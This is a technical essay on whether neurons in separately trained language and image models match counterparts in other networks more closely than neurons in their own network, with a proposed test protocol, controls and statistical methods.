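Two layers can hold identical information whatever the sign of $D$. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be uncorrelated features of equal variance. In each row of the table, every neuron in either network equals a weighted sum of the other network's neurons.

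| Neurons of A | Neurons of B | Best match across networks | Best match within a network | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1,\ f_2$ | $f_1,\ f_2$ | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| $f_1,\ f_1,\ f_2,\ f_2$ | $f_1,\ f_1,\ f_2,\ f_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $f_1,\ 0.8f_1+0.6f_2$ | $f_2,\ -0.6f_1+0.8f_2$ | 0.3 on average | 0.8 | −0.5 |

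## The argument for the hypothesis, premise by premise

Because two layers with the same information can have a positive or a negative $D$, any argument for the hypothesis has to be about how training divides features among neurons. The argument has three premises:

- shared features: networks trained on the same data learn largely the same features
- dedicated neurons: many features get a neuron mostly to themselves
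- few copies: a network rarely gives one feature to several neurons

If independently trained networks learn the same features and dedicate a neuron to each, a neuron in one network will have a close match in another. Its best match within its own network will be poor if that network contains few duplicate neurons.

To see how each premise matters, suppose every neuron gets 90 percent of its variance from uncorrelated features $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and 10 percent from a quirk that all neurons in its network share.

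| Premise that fails | Neurons of A | Neurons of B | Best match across networks | Best match within a network | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $f_1,\ f_2$ | $f_1,\ f_2$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Shared features | $f_1,\ f_2$ | $f_3,\ f_4$ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Dedicated neurons | $f_1+f_2,\ f_3+f_4$ | $f_1-f_2,\ f_3-f_4$ | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Few copies | $f_1,\ f_1,\ f_2,\ f_2$ | $f_1,\ f_1,\ f_2,\ f_2$ | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

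Here $D$ is negative if any one premise fails. But networks that group features in shifted pairs have a $D$ of +0.5 without any dedicated neurons, so the premises are enough for a positive $D$ but not necessary.

Most of the evidence for shared features comes from comparing whole layers, which are similar across seeds once a rotation has aligned them. Checking individual features is harder, because even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer differ in many of the features they learn.

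### Which features get their own neuron

Dravid and colleagues built their analytical model to explain why larger networks have more shared neurons, but a smaller fraction of their neurons are shared. It treats the $N$ neurons in a layer as a limited resource that the network divides among features.

The model ranks features by importance, meaning how much a clean reading of the feature would reduce the loss. Importance falls as a power of rank:

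$$w_r\propto r^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>1$$

With $\beta=2$, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

Each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of features plus some noise. If feature $r$ has weight $W_{jr}$ in neuron $j$, and all features are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, the feature's isolation in that neuron is its signal divided by the interference:

$$s_{jr}=\frac{W_{jr}^2}{\sigma^2+\sum_{k\ne r}W_{jk}^2}$$

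where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. A feature that contributes 6 units of variance to a neuron, while other features contribute 1.5 and noise 0.5, has an isolation of 3. The feature's overall score $s_r$ is its isolation in whichever neuron isolates it best.

Isolation determines how well neurons match across networks. If two networks isolate a feature equally well and their interference is unrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is

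$$r_{\text{cross}}=\frac{s_r}{1+s_r}$$

An isolation of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75. In the model, a feature counts as detectable if its isolation is at least a threshold $\tau > 1$. Such a feature accounts for more than half of the neuron's variance, so a neuron can have at most one detectable feature.

The network then chooses the scores that solve

$$\max_{s_r\ge0}\ \sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le\kappa N$$

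where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm represents diminishing returns. Raising a feature's isolation from 0 to 1 halves the remaining uncertainty about it, while raising it from 9 to 10 reduces the uncertainty only from 0.1 to 0.091. The budget grows in proportion to $N$ because the model assumes that the average variance per neuron stays bounded as the layer grows. The solution is

$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

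where $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Substituting this into the correlation formula gives $1-(r/r_0)^\beta$. The next table uses $\beta=2$ and $\kappa=1$, for which $r_0=1+\sqrt N$ in the model's continuous approximation.

| Feature rank | Cross-model correlation, 10,000 neurons | Cross-model correlation, 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
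| 100 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of $\tau=3$, the smaller network has about 50 detectable features and the larger one about 500, so a hundredfold increase in neurons gives only a tenfold increase in detectable features.

The number of detectable features grows slowly because most of a larger budget goes to features that already have a neuron. At the optimum, the marginal benefit of isolation, $w_r/(1+s_r)$, is the same for every feature with a positive score. This shared benefit must fall by a factor of $10^\beta$ before it is worth isolating a feature at ten times the previous cutoff rank. For every feature inside the old cutoff, $1+s_r$ then rises by the same factor. With $\beta=2$, isolating ten times as many features therefore takes about a hundred times the budget. In general, the number grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

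### What the model assumes

The model assumes that both networks have the same features with the same ranking, that there are always more features than neurons, and that the interference in one network is unrelated to that in the other. Dravid and colleagues leave open whether gradient-based training leads to the optimal allocation.

The measured growth exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. They only weakly support the model, because Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately, and any exponent between 0 and 1 fits some $\beta$ above 1. The prediction that shared neurons become more selective with size, while the others do not, is a better test, and measurements of selectivity match it.

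They also simulated pairs of networks with 1,024 to 131,072 artificial neurons and four features per neuron. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching recovered the predicted growth, with exponents within about 0.05 of $1/\beta$. But the simulation gave each isolated feature exactly one neuron, built in the isolation that the theory predicts, and made interference independent in each network. It therefore confirms that the matching finds isolated features if they exist, but doesn't test whether trained networks have them.

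The model also can't show whether copies are useful. It scores each feature only by its best neuron, so a second neuron for the same feature adds no value by assumption.

### The 2026 dispute over single jobs

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposes that a network with too few neurons combines unrelated features. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that trained networks mostly don't do this. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with newer design improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable.

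Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions were coarser but did not combine unrelated things. For example, smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks even the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects a single feature, a V shape found in both. If networks group features by resemblance, two networks trained from different seeds are more likely to form the same groups than if the grouping were arbitrary, which would support the hypothesis.

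Cammarata estimates that 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Many apparent extra jobs are offshoots of the main one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so we can't tell from the two figures how much cleaner the neurons themselves have become.

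Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, traced circuits to find which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode. A mode that rare would hardly change the neuron's correlation with a Colorado neuron in another network.

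Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. This supports the idea that a neuron has a single effect, but not that it has a single trigger, since their "John" neuron adds the same name in unrelated contexts. They interpreted the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy text positions distort the averages it relies on. Their improved version more reliably reveals the concepts a model uses in intermediate steps, so the 1 percent estimate would be worth repeating with that version.

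Other work on neuron outputs fits the older view better. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed a method that separates a neuron's weights into "vocabulary channels", directions that each affect a small set of tokens. If a neuron has several unrelated channels, its output combines several concepts. The results could still be compatible with Shone and Dunlap's if most of a neuron's channels are related.

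### Replies to the single-job view

*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings. Hilton's estimate is compatible with each neuron having a single job, because researchers could know what every neuron responds to and still not understand how millions of them work together.

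Another objection is that the tests mostly use ordinary text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the same tests run on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron could have a different function in these than in ordinary text. The same caution applies to cross-model correlations, which researchers have also measured mostly on ordinary text.

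In the study of 23 models, inneratom-ai counted the neurons each model needed per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had reported. Four of the model families were dense, meaning that every token goes through all the neurons.

| Dense model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
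| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the number of neurons needed per token rose, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the share needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. A model that represents more features of each token needs more neurons even if each neuron represents only one feature, so the rising number per token isn't evidence that neurons represent several.

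In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. inneratom-ai's second finding, which is more relevant to dedicated neurons, is that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router, so some of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues studied, and that model's router depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 percent estimate.

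Linsefors (2026) takes a position between the two sides in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects models near full capacity to compress features in the running vector, where compression is needed much more, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This view supports dedicated neurons but conflicts with Dravid and colleagues' model, in which the neurons always have to represent more features than there are neurons.

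The two sides also disagree about whether neurons are harder to interpret in larger networks. In Dravid and colleagues' model, most neurons in a large network carry mixtures of features, and GPT-5.4 found a single feature less often in the unmatched neurons of larger image models. Cammarata, however, reports readable neurons at every size. GPT-5.4's absolute rates are not very reliable, because it found fewer single-feature neurons when it saw more images per neuron. But the difference between matched and unmatched neurons was stable, which suggests that unmatched neurons really are harder to describe.

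### Clear neurons without counterparts

Even if about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, most of them may have no close match in another network. In the GPT-2 models, only 1 to 5 percent of neurons met the criterion for universality. The two figures come from different models, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but both could be true of the same network.

One reason is that two networks can divide the same material differently. Suppose legal English, legal French, medical English and medical French each make up 1 percent of a text collection. Network A has one neuron for the two legal categories and one for the two medical categories, while network B has one for the two English categories and one for the two French categories. Each neuron is on for all text in its categories and off otherwise. Each has one clear function, but the best correlation across the networks is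 only 0.49. Although no neuron has a true counterpart in the other network, $D$ is still about +0.51 because the neurons within each network are almost uncorrelated.

Offshoots can also differ between seeds. Suppose two neurons in different networks share a main job that supplies 60 percent of each neuron's variance, and unrelated offshoots supply the rest. The neurons would correlate at 0.6, even though both fit the description "one main job".

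Rare features pose another problem. Suppose 1,000 features are about equally useful, and each network has 100 neurons left for them. If each network learns a random 100 of them, only about 10 percent of these neurons have a counterpart in any other given network. This can't happen in Dravid and colleagues' model, because both networks rank the features in exactly the same order. In real training, small differences in data order could determine which of these features a network learns.

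### Copying a neuron or using it for something new

A spare neuron can either represent a new feature or help average out errors in reading an existing one. This averaging matters most for important features.

We can compare the two uses by extending Dravid and colleagues' model to count the combined reading of several neurons. If their interference is unrelated, two neurons with an isolation of 9 are together as good as one with 18 and use the same amount of the budget, so copying neither helps nor hurts in the extended model. But the model sets no limit on a single neuron. With $\beta=2$, the optimal solution puts about 60 percent of the layer's variance into the neuron for the most important feature, which is hardly realistic.

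Now suppose that no neuron can have an isolation above 9. Using a free neuron for a new feature of importance $w_{\text{new}}$ gains

$$w_{\text{new}}\log(1+9)\approx2.30\,w_{\text{new}}$$

Using it as a second neuron for a feature of importance $w_{\text{old}}$ gains

$$w_{\text{old}}\log\frac{1+18}{1+9}\approx0.64\,w_{\text{old}}$$

Adding a second neuron for an old feature is better than adding a first neuron for a new one if the old feature is more than 3.6 times as important. With $\beta=2$, a second neuron for the feature at rank 100 is worth more than a first neuron for any feature beyond about rank 190. Scarcity therefore doesn't rule out copies, and the most important features are the most likely to have them. This fits the near-duplicates of universal neurons in GPT-2.

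Copies are less useful if their errors are correlated. With an error correlation of 0.5, the combined isolation is 12 instead of 18, and the old feature has to be about 8.8 times as important as the new one. Two neurons with the same input weights in the same layer make identical errors, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error. Useful copies therefore need different input weights, and few of the near-duplicates in GPT-2 had nearly identical input weights.

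The most useful copies have independent errors, so they leave the gap at about zero. Only copies with related errors, which are less useful, make it negative.

Neurons may not be scarce in every layer. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70 percent of neurons never activated on a large and varied text collection. This weakens the scarcity argument, but it also shows that training doesn't automatically turn spare neurons into copies. Linsefors cites work that broke a model's weights into components and found fewer active MLP components than neurons. This would support the idea of dedicated neurons, but it could also mean that several neurons share a component.

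A network can also use several neurons for one task without those neurons being copies of each other. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent different concepts related to the fact.

Arithmetic gives a more precise example. Goodfire describes an addition mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, in which clusters of neurons respond periodically to numbers and specialise in parts of the problem, such as the remainder after division by 2 or by 5. If we idealise a remainder-by-5 neuron as $\cos(2\pi x/5+\varphi)$, the correlation between two such neurons is the cosine of the difference between their phases $\varphi$. Ten neurons with evenly spaced phases are 36 degrees apart, so each has a best match of 0.81 in its own network. If another network has ten with the same spacing but a random offset,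 the nearest phase there is at most 18 degrees away, and the average best match is about 0.98. $D$ is then +0.17, although ten neurons share the task. Remainder-by-2 neurons can't spread out this way because they distinguish only odd from even, so any two have a correlation of 1 or −1.

### Where the argument is strongest

The argument is strongest for features of intermediate importance. Such a feature must be useful enough to get a neuron in every network, but not so useful that a second neuron for it would help more than a neuron for a new feature. Dravid and colleagues found neurons for specialised content, such as JavaScript code, in larger models, and these are plausible candidates. The argument is weaker for very common features, such as single frequent tokens, because their neurons often have near-duplicates. It is also weaker for rare features, because the seed may determine which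 ones get a neuron and how the network groups the rest.

How many neurons the argument covers depends on how many have a single job, which is disputed. If Dravid and colleagues' model is right, neurons dedicated to one feature are a minority that shrinks as networks grow, and the sign of $D$ depends mostly on the other neurons. If Cammarata is right, the argument could apply to most neurons, but only if separately trained networks also divide features among neurons in the same way.

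## How to run a direct test

Researchers can use public models to measure whether separately trained networks divide features among neurons in the same way. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have compared each neuron's best match in its own network with its best match in another.

Two studies come close to a direct test. *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) shows correlations for the first 100 neurons, both within each of two digit-recognition networks and between them, to illustrate a method of aligning the networks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) measures each neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in another system, which is the cross-model term in the nearest-neighbour gap $D$. Neurons that separated features more cleanly had better matches, both between four image networks and between the brains of two macaques. The pattern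 was weaker between three language models, but they received only single words, so that result provides little evidence about neurons that depend on context.

### Choosing the networks

Most language models have been trained only once, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) lists as an obstacle for the field. The best public collection for this test is PolyPythias, which has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with checkpoints for each run, including one from before the first training step. Van der Wal and colleagues identified seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model as outliers, which leaves eight seeds at that size.

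The collection also has six extra versions of Pythia-160M. According to van der Wal and colleagues, three differ from the original only in data order and three only in initial weights, so they can show which of the two affects $D$ more. They are unsuitable for the main test because if two runs start from the same weights, neuron 17, for example, starts out identical in both and may end up with the same role.

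Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* offers five GPT2-small and five GPT2-medium runs, the family that Gurnee and colleagues used. One of the medium runs, Arwen, may be a problem. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a 2023 bug report about whether Arwen's checkpoints are an outlier. If the letters in Gurnee and colleagues' model names are initials, Arwen is the run in which they counted 1,253 universal neurons.

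There is less choice among larger models. *DataDecide* (2025) has three seeds for sizes up to about 1 billion parameters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, using 23,000 GPU-hours. These would be a better set if their weights are public. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but those are not available.

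Whoever runs the test should decide which seeds to exclude before computing any similarities. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) excludes a Pythia run if its loss on recent text is more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows why the rule should depend on quality alone. Only five of its eight seeds converged, and the collapsed models looked easier to interpret than the healthy ones. A collapsed network could distort $D$ too, because neurons that represent less variety are probably more alike.

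### The calculation

The test needs text that none of the models saw in training. Dravid and colleagues chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stable matches and compute. The researcher splits the text into halves by document, because tokens from the same document resemble one another, and then runs the same text through every model.

```
for each seed m and each half h of the text:
    for each neuron:
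        subtract its mean activation at each position
        divide by the standard deviation of what is left
    Z[m,h] = result        (one row per token, one column per neuron)

for all seeds m, n and each half h:
    R[m,n,h] = transpose(Z[m,h]) * Z[n,h] / number of tokens

for each ordered pair of different seeds (A, B):
    for each neuron i of A:
        own   = candidate neurons of A, without i
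        other = random selection of B's candidates, same size as own
        k = neuron in own   with the highest R[A,A,1][i,k]
        j = neuron in other with the highest R[A,B,1][i,j]
        d[i] = R[A,B,2][i,j] - R[A,A,2][i,k]
    D[A,B,layer] = mean of d over the neurons in that layer

exchange the two halves, repeat, and average
```

Along with $D$, the share of neurons with a positive gap and both best-match correlations are worth reporting for each layer, since a gap of zero can come from two good matches or two poor ones. In gated models, where a neuron's sign is arbitrary, the search should use absolute correlations.

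The full test on five seeds of GPT2-medium would take roughly seven hours on an A100, a common data-centre GPU, at $10^{14}$ operations per second. Two networks have $98{,}304^2\approx 9.7$ billion cross-model neuron pairs, and each network has about 4.8 billion within-model pairs. Five seeds make ten pairs of networks, so the test needs about $97+24=121$ billion correlations. With 10 million tokens, this takes about $2.4\times10^{18}$ additions and multiplications.

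In practice the test will take longer. Dravid and colleagues needed about 4 A100-hours to match two of their smallest models and 192 to match two of their largest. A safer plan allows around 100 A100-hours for the fifteen comparisons (ten between networks and five within networks).

Storing the activations would take about 2 terabytes per seed, so the program should read the text in batches and add up the products of activations as it goes. A full table of correlations between two networks takes 39 gigabytes, which fits on an 80-gigabyte A100. Dravid and colleagues' published code avoids storing the full table by keeping only the best candidates for each neuron. One could get the within-model half of the comparison by giving the code the same model twice and excluding each neuron's match with itself.

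A student could start with Pythia-160M, which has 36,864 neurons. Comparing all ten seeds takes about 68 billion correlations, slightly more than half as many as comparing five seeds of GPT2-medium, and covers twice as many independent networks.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The within-network and cross-network searches should cover equal numbers of neurons, because a larger pool raises the highest correlation. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranks neurons by their best correlation with any neuron in all the other models at once. Using that score as the cross-model half of $D$ would favour the hypothesis, so the test should search one other network at a time. It should also leave out neurons that almost never vary before equalising the pools, because seeds may differ in how many such neurons they have.

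Each neuron's best match should be chosen on one half of the text and scored on the other, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Noise is negligible for a neuron that fires often, but a neuron that fires on one token in a million fires only about ten times in 10 million tokens. Its best match may be a coincidence on those few tokens, and such a match should disappear in the other half of the text. The error can also differ between within-network and cross-network pairs. If a neuron has one clear duplicate in its own network and hundreds of equally weak matches in the other, choosing the highest of the weak ones inflates the cross-network score more.

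It is worth searching for matching neurons both across all layers and within the same layer. A role may be in layer 5 of one seed and layer 6 of another. A same-layer search would miss that counterpart, which makes $D$ too low, and would also miss duplicates in neighbouring layers of the neuron's own network, which makes $D$ too high. Searching all layers avoids both errors. The same-layer search takes 1/24 of the compute for GPT2-medium and shows whether neurons in the same layer have different roles.

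The test should exclude the start-of-text token, because a few extreme activations there can dominate a correlation. Some neurons also respond to a token's position, so two that fire mainly near the beginning of a text will correlate whatever else they do. Subtracting each neuron's average activation at each position removes this effect. But responding to position can be a neuron's real role, so it would be useful to run the test without the subtraction too.

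**Rare tokens.** Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions for frequent tokens and function words converge across seeds faster and more reliably than those for rare tokens and content words. Common tokens dominate correlations, so $D$ could be positive for ordinary text but negative for rare tokens. Computing $D$ on rare tokens alone would test this.

### A rotation baseline for both kinds of pair

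Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a random-rotation baseline from matches across networks. Subtracting it only from the cross-model side of $D$ would bias the test against the hypothesis, because within-model matches are also higher when a layer's activity varies in only a few directions.

The within-model baseline has a complication, since a random mixture of network A's neurons includes neuron $i$ itself. We can remove $i$ from each mixture without drawing a new one for every neuron. If $C$ is the table of correlations within A and column $j$ of a random matrix $Q$ gives the weights of mixture $j$, then the correlation of neuron $i$ with the mixture of all the others is

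$$\tilde r_{ij}=\frac{(CQ)_{ij}-Q_{ij}}{\sqrt{(Q^{\top}CQ)_{jj}-2Q_{ij}(CQ)_{ij}+Q_{ij}^2}}$$

The numerator subtracts the neuron's correlation with itself, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the remaining mixture. The corrected gap is then

$$D_{\text{excess}}=(\text{best cross}-\text{rotated cross})-(\text{best within}-\text{rotated within})$$

averaged over neurons, where each "rotated" term is the best match among the mixtures. For example, best matches of 0.40 across networks and 0.30 within one give a gap of +0.10. If the baselines are 0.35 and 0.20, the excess gap is $0.05-0.10=-0.05$. The neuron does have a closer match in the other network, but most of that match comes from the shared space.

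### Networks with a known answer

Before interpreting $D$ for real seeds, a researcher should run the same program on cases where the answer is known or where the neurons have no learned roles.

| Comparison | What to expect | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Network A and a copy with its neurons in a different order | Every best cross-model match is 1, so $D$ is 1 minus the average best within-model match | Faults in the matching |
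| Network A and a random rotation of its activations | The cross-model match falls to the rotation baseline | Mistaking a shared space for shared neurons |
| Two untrained networks | No learned roles, but some similarity from the design and the text | Crediting training with similarity that was there from the start |
| Trained networks with misaligned text | Both best matches close to zero | Matches due to chance or to the distribution of activations |

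The permuted copy also gives the highest $D$ that a network can reach, because no correlation exceeds 1. If the average best within-model match is 0.6, $D$ can't be higher than 0.4, so a measured $D$ of 0.1 is a quarter of the maximum.

Wang and colleagues found some similarity between untrained networks and attributed it to their weights coming from the same random distribution. Pythia's step 0 checkpoints can serve as an untrained control. If $D$ is −0.2 before training and −0.05 after it, the hypothesis is still false for the trained networks, but training has moved $D$ in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

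The researcher also needs to compare neurons within one model on misaligned inputs, which Dravid and colleagues' cross-model test did not require. This means correlating a neuron's activations on one text with its neighbours' activations on another. Shuffling all tokens leaves only chance matches. Swapping whole texts while keeping each token's position also leaves matches caused by position, so the difference between the two versions shows how well the program has removed the effects of position.

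### Errors that neurons inherit from earlier layers

The main difficulty is that neurons in one network inherit the same errors from earlier layers. These shared errors raise within-model correlations even between neurons with different roles, and none of the controls so far removes their effect.

To exaggerate the effect, suppose networks A, B and C each have one neuron for French text and one for legal text, and the two features are uncorrelated. Each neuron gets 40 percent of its variance from its feature and 60 percent from a quirk shared by all neurons in its network. A's French neuron then has a correlation of 0.6 with A's legal neuron but only 0.4 with B's French neuron. The gap is −0.2, even though the neuron's only true counterparts are the French neurons in B and C.

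Neuroscientists can estimate noise by repeating a measurement. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose comparing the differences between brains with the differences between a model and brains, and they correct the similarities for how consistent the recordings are. This correction does not help here because a trained network gives the same activations every time it reads the same text. Its quirks are a fixed result of the training run, so repetition can't average them out.

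**Comparison through a third network.** We can instead describe each neuron by its correlations with the neurons of a third seed, C:

$$p_i=\big(r(a_i,c_1),\,r(a_i,c_2),\,\dots,\,r(a_i,c_n)\big)$$

The similarity of two neurons is the cosine between their profiles. A's quirk is unrelated to anything in C, so it doesn't affect the profiles. In the example, the French neurons in A and B both have the profile (0.4, 0), while A's legal neuron has (0, 0.4). The similarity is now 1 across networks and 0 within A, so the gap changes from −0.2 to +1. If A had a second French neuron, its profile would also be (0.4, 0) and the gap would be 0, so the measure still counts real duplicates within a network.

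This method doesn't require running the models again, because the program has already computed the correlations. With five seeds, any of three networks can serve as the third network for a given pair, and the results should not depend much on which one is used.

This method can also be biased in favour of the hypothesis. If A has two neurons for a feature that C never learned, both profiles consist mostly of noise, and the method misses a real within-model match. The affected neurons can be identified by the length of their profiles, because a profile no longer than those from misaligned text carries no information. The method can also miss differences between neurons. If C has one neuron for all legal text, two neurons for different kinds of contract may look identical. I would therefore use this version to check the ordinary $D$, not to replace it.

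**Moving a neuron into the other network.** Another option is to give both kinds of pair a shared input. The researcher fits a rotation $R$ that aligns B's running vectors $x_B$ with A's, and then computes what A's neuron $i$ would do with B's input:

$$a_i^{B}(t)=\sigma\big(w_i\cdot R\,x_B(t)+b_i\big)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the neuron's input weights and constant. Correlating $a_i^{B}$ with B's neurons compares neurons that all depend on B's earlier layers, just as A's neurons all depend on A's. A poor alignment would lower the cross-model correlations. The correlation between $a_i^{B}$ and the neuron's original activation $a_i$ indicates how much the neuron changes when it is moved into B.

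**Output effects and ablations.** Vocabulary effects come from the weights alone, so errors in the activations can't influence them. But all the neurons in a network share an unembedding matrix, and its quirks could make their effects look alike. Ablation effects have a similar problem, because they depend on the later layers that the neurons share. Each measure is therefore somewhat biased towards within-model pairs. These biases lower $D$, so a positive $D$ on all the measures would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. A negative $D$ is harder to interpret unless it persists in the comparison through a third network.

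### Counting networks instead of neurons

Five seeds of GPT2-medium have almost half a million neurons in total, but they are only five independent training runs. They form ten pairs, and each network appears in four of them. If one network happens to have many duplicate neurons, those duplicates lower $D$ in all four of its pairs.

Suppose each network shifts $D$ by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma_g$ in every pair it belongs to, and each pair adds its own variation $\sigma_e$. With $K$ networks, the variance of the average over all pairs is

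$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{4\sigma_g^2}{K}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{K(K-1)}$$

For $\sigma_g=0.02$, $\sigma_e=0.01$ and five networks, the standard error is about 0.018. Treating the ten pairs as independent would give 0.0095, about half the correct value. With ten networks, the standard error falls to 0.013. The same caution applies to the standard two-sample test that Feather and colleagues propose for distances between brains, because distances that involve the same brain are not independent either.

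In practice, a researcher can leave out one network at a time and recompute the average. If $\bar D_{(-k)}$ is the result without network $k$, and $m$ is the mean of these results, the jackknife estimate of the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\bar D_{(-k)}-m\big)^2}$$

As a rough guide, a 95 percent interval extends 2.8 standard errors in each direction for five networks and 2.3 for ten. In the example, that is about ±0.05 and ±0.03. A bootstrap, which draws networks at random with replacement, also works if the program skips comparisons that pair a network with its own copy, because those pairs would have the $D$ of the permuted control.

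An even simpler check splits ten seeds into five pairs with no network in common, so the pairs are independent. If positive and negative values were equally likely, the chance of all five being positive would be 1 in 32. The results of all these methods apply only to the model family tested, so other families need their own seeds.

### Nearest-neighbour two-sample tests

Schilling (1986) and Henze (1988) studied the two-sample test that counts nearest neighbours from the same sample. For two networks with $n$ neurons each, and one neighbour per neuron, the statistic is

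$$T=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n}\mathbf 1\{\text{the nearest neighbour of neuron } i \text{ is in its own network}\}$$

If there are no ties, $1-T$ is the share of neurons with a positive gap, before any correction for pool size. If all neurons were independent draws from one population, $T$ would average just under one half. The hypothesis predicts a lower value, while the classic test is used to detect a higher one.

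The usual significance level for this test would be badly misleading because it assumes that neurons are independent draws, whereas neurons in one network train together and share earlier layers. With 196,608 neurons across two GPT2-medium networks, the standard error of $T$ under independence is only 0.11 to 0.16 percentage points, depending on how many nearest neighbours are mutual. If 51 percent of neurons had their nearest neighbour in the other network, the result would be six to nine standard errors from chance, yet the excess could vanish with another pair of seeds. Shuffling the network labels of individual neurons has the same problem, so the jackknife over networks is the better choice for $T$ as well as for $D$.

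Independence also matters for mutual matches. *Rosetta Neurons* justifies its matching rule with a result that mutual nearest neighbours are most likely when both sets come from the same distribution. A network and its permuted copy have more mutual matches than two independent samples from one distribution, because each neuron has an exact partner. A large number of mutual matches can therefore mean that two networks are more alike than independent samples would be.

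### Separating universal neurons from the rest

Universal neurons are too few to determine $D$ for the whole network, so their average gap is worth reporting separately. If a researcher selects neurons that match well in network B and then computes their gap with B, some of those matches will be due to chance, and $D$ will be too high. Classifying A's neurons using seeds C, D and E and then measuring the gap with B avoids this problem. This loses little, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the strength of a neuron's best match varies little from copy to copy.

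### Possible outcomes

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| $D$ and the excess gap are both positive, also with output effects and ablations | The hypothesis is true for this model family |
| $D$ is positive but the excess gap is not | The closest matches are in other networks, but mainly because the networks share a space |
| $D$ is near zero and both best matches are strong | Networks share roles, and each network has several neurons for a role |
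| $D$ is near zero and both best matches are weak | Most neurons have no close counterpart in either network |
| $D$ is negative, but positive in the comparison through a third network | Errors from earlier layers hide closer counterparts in other networks, if the profiles carry enough information |
| $D$ is negative on every measure, including the comparison through a third network | The hypothesis is false for this family, because of duplicates or roles specific to one network |
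| $D$ is negative, but more than half of neurons have a positive gap | Most neurons fit the hypothesis, while a minority have very close duplicates |
| Universal neurons have a positive gap and the others a negative one | The hypothesis holds only for a small group of recurring neurons |
| Universal neurons have a negative gap and the others a positive one | Recurring roles have duplicates, while the other neurons differ more from those in their own network |
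| The sign changes between layers or model sizes | There is no single answer, and results from small models may not hold for large ones |
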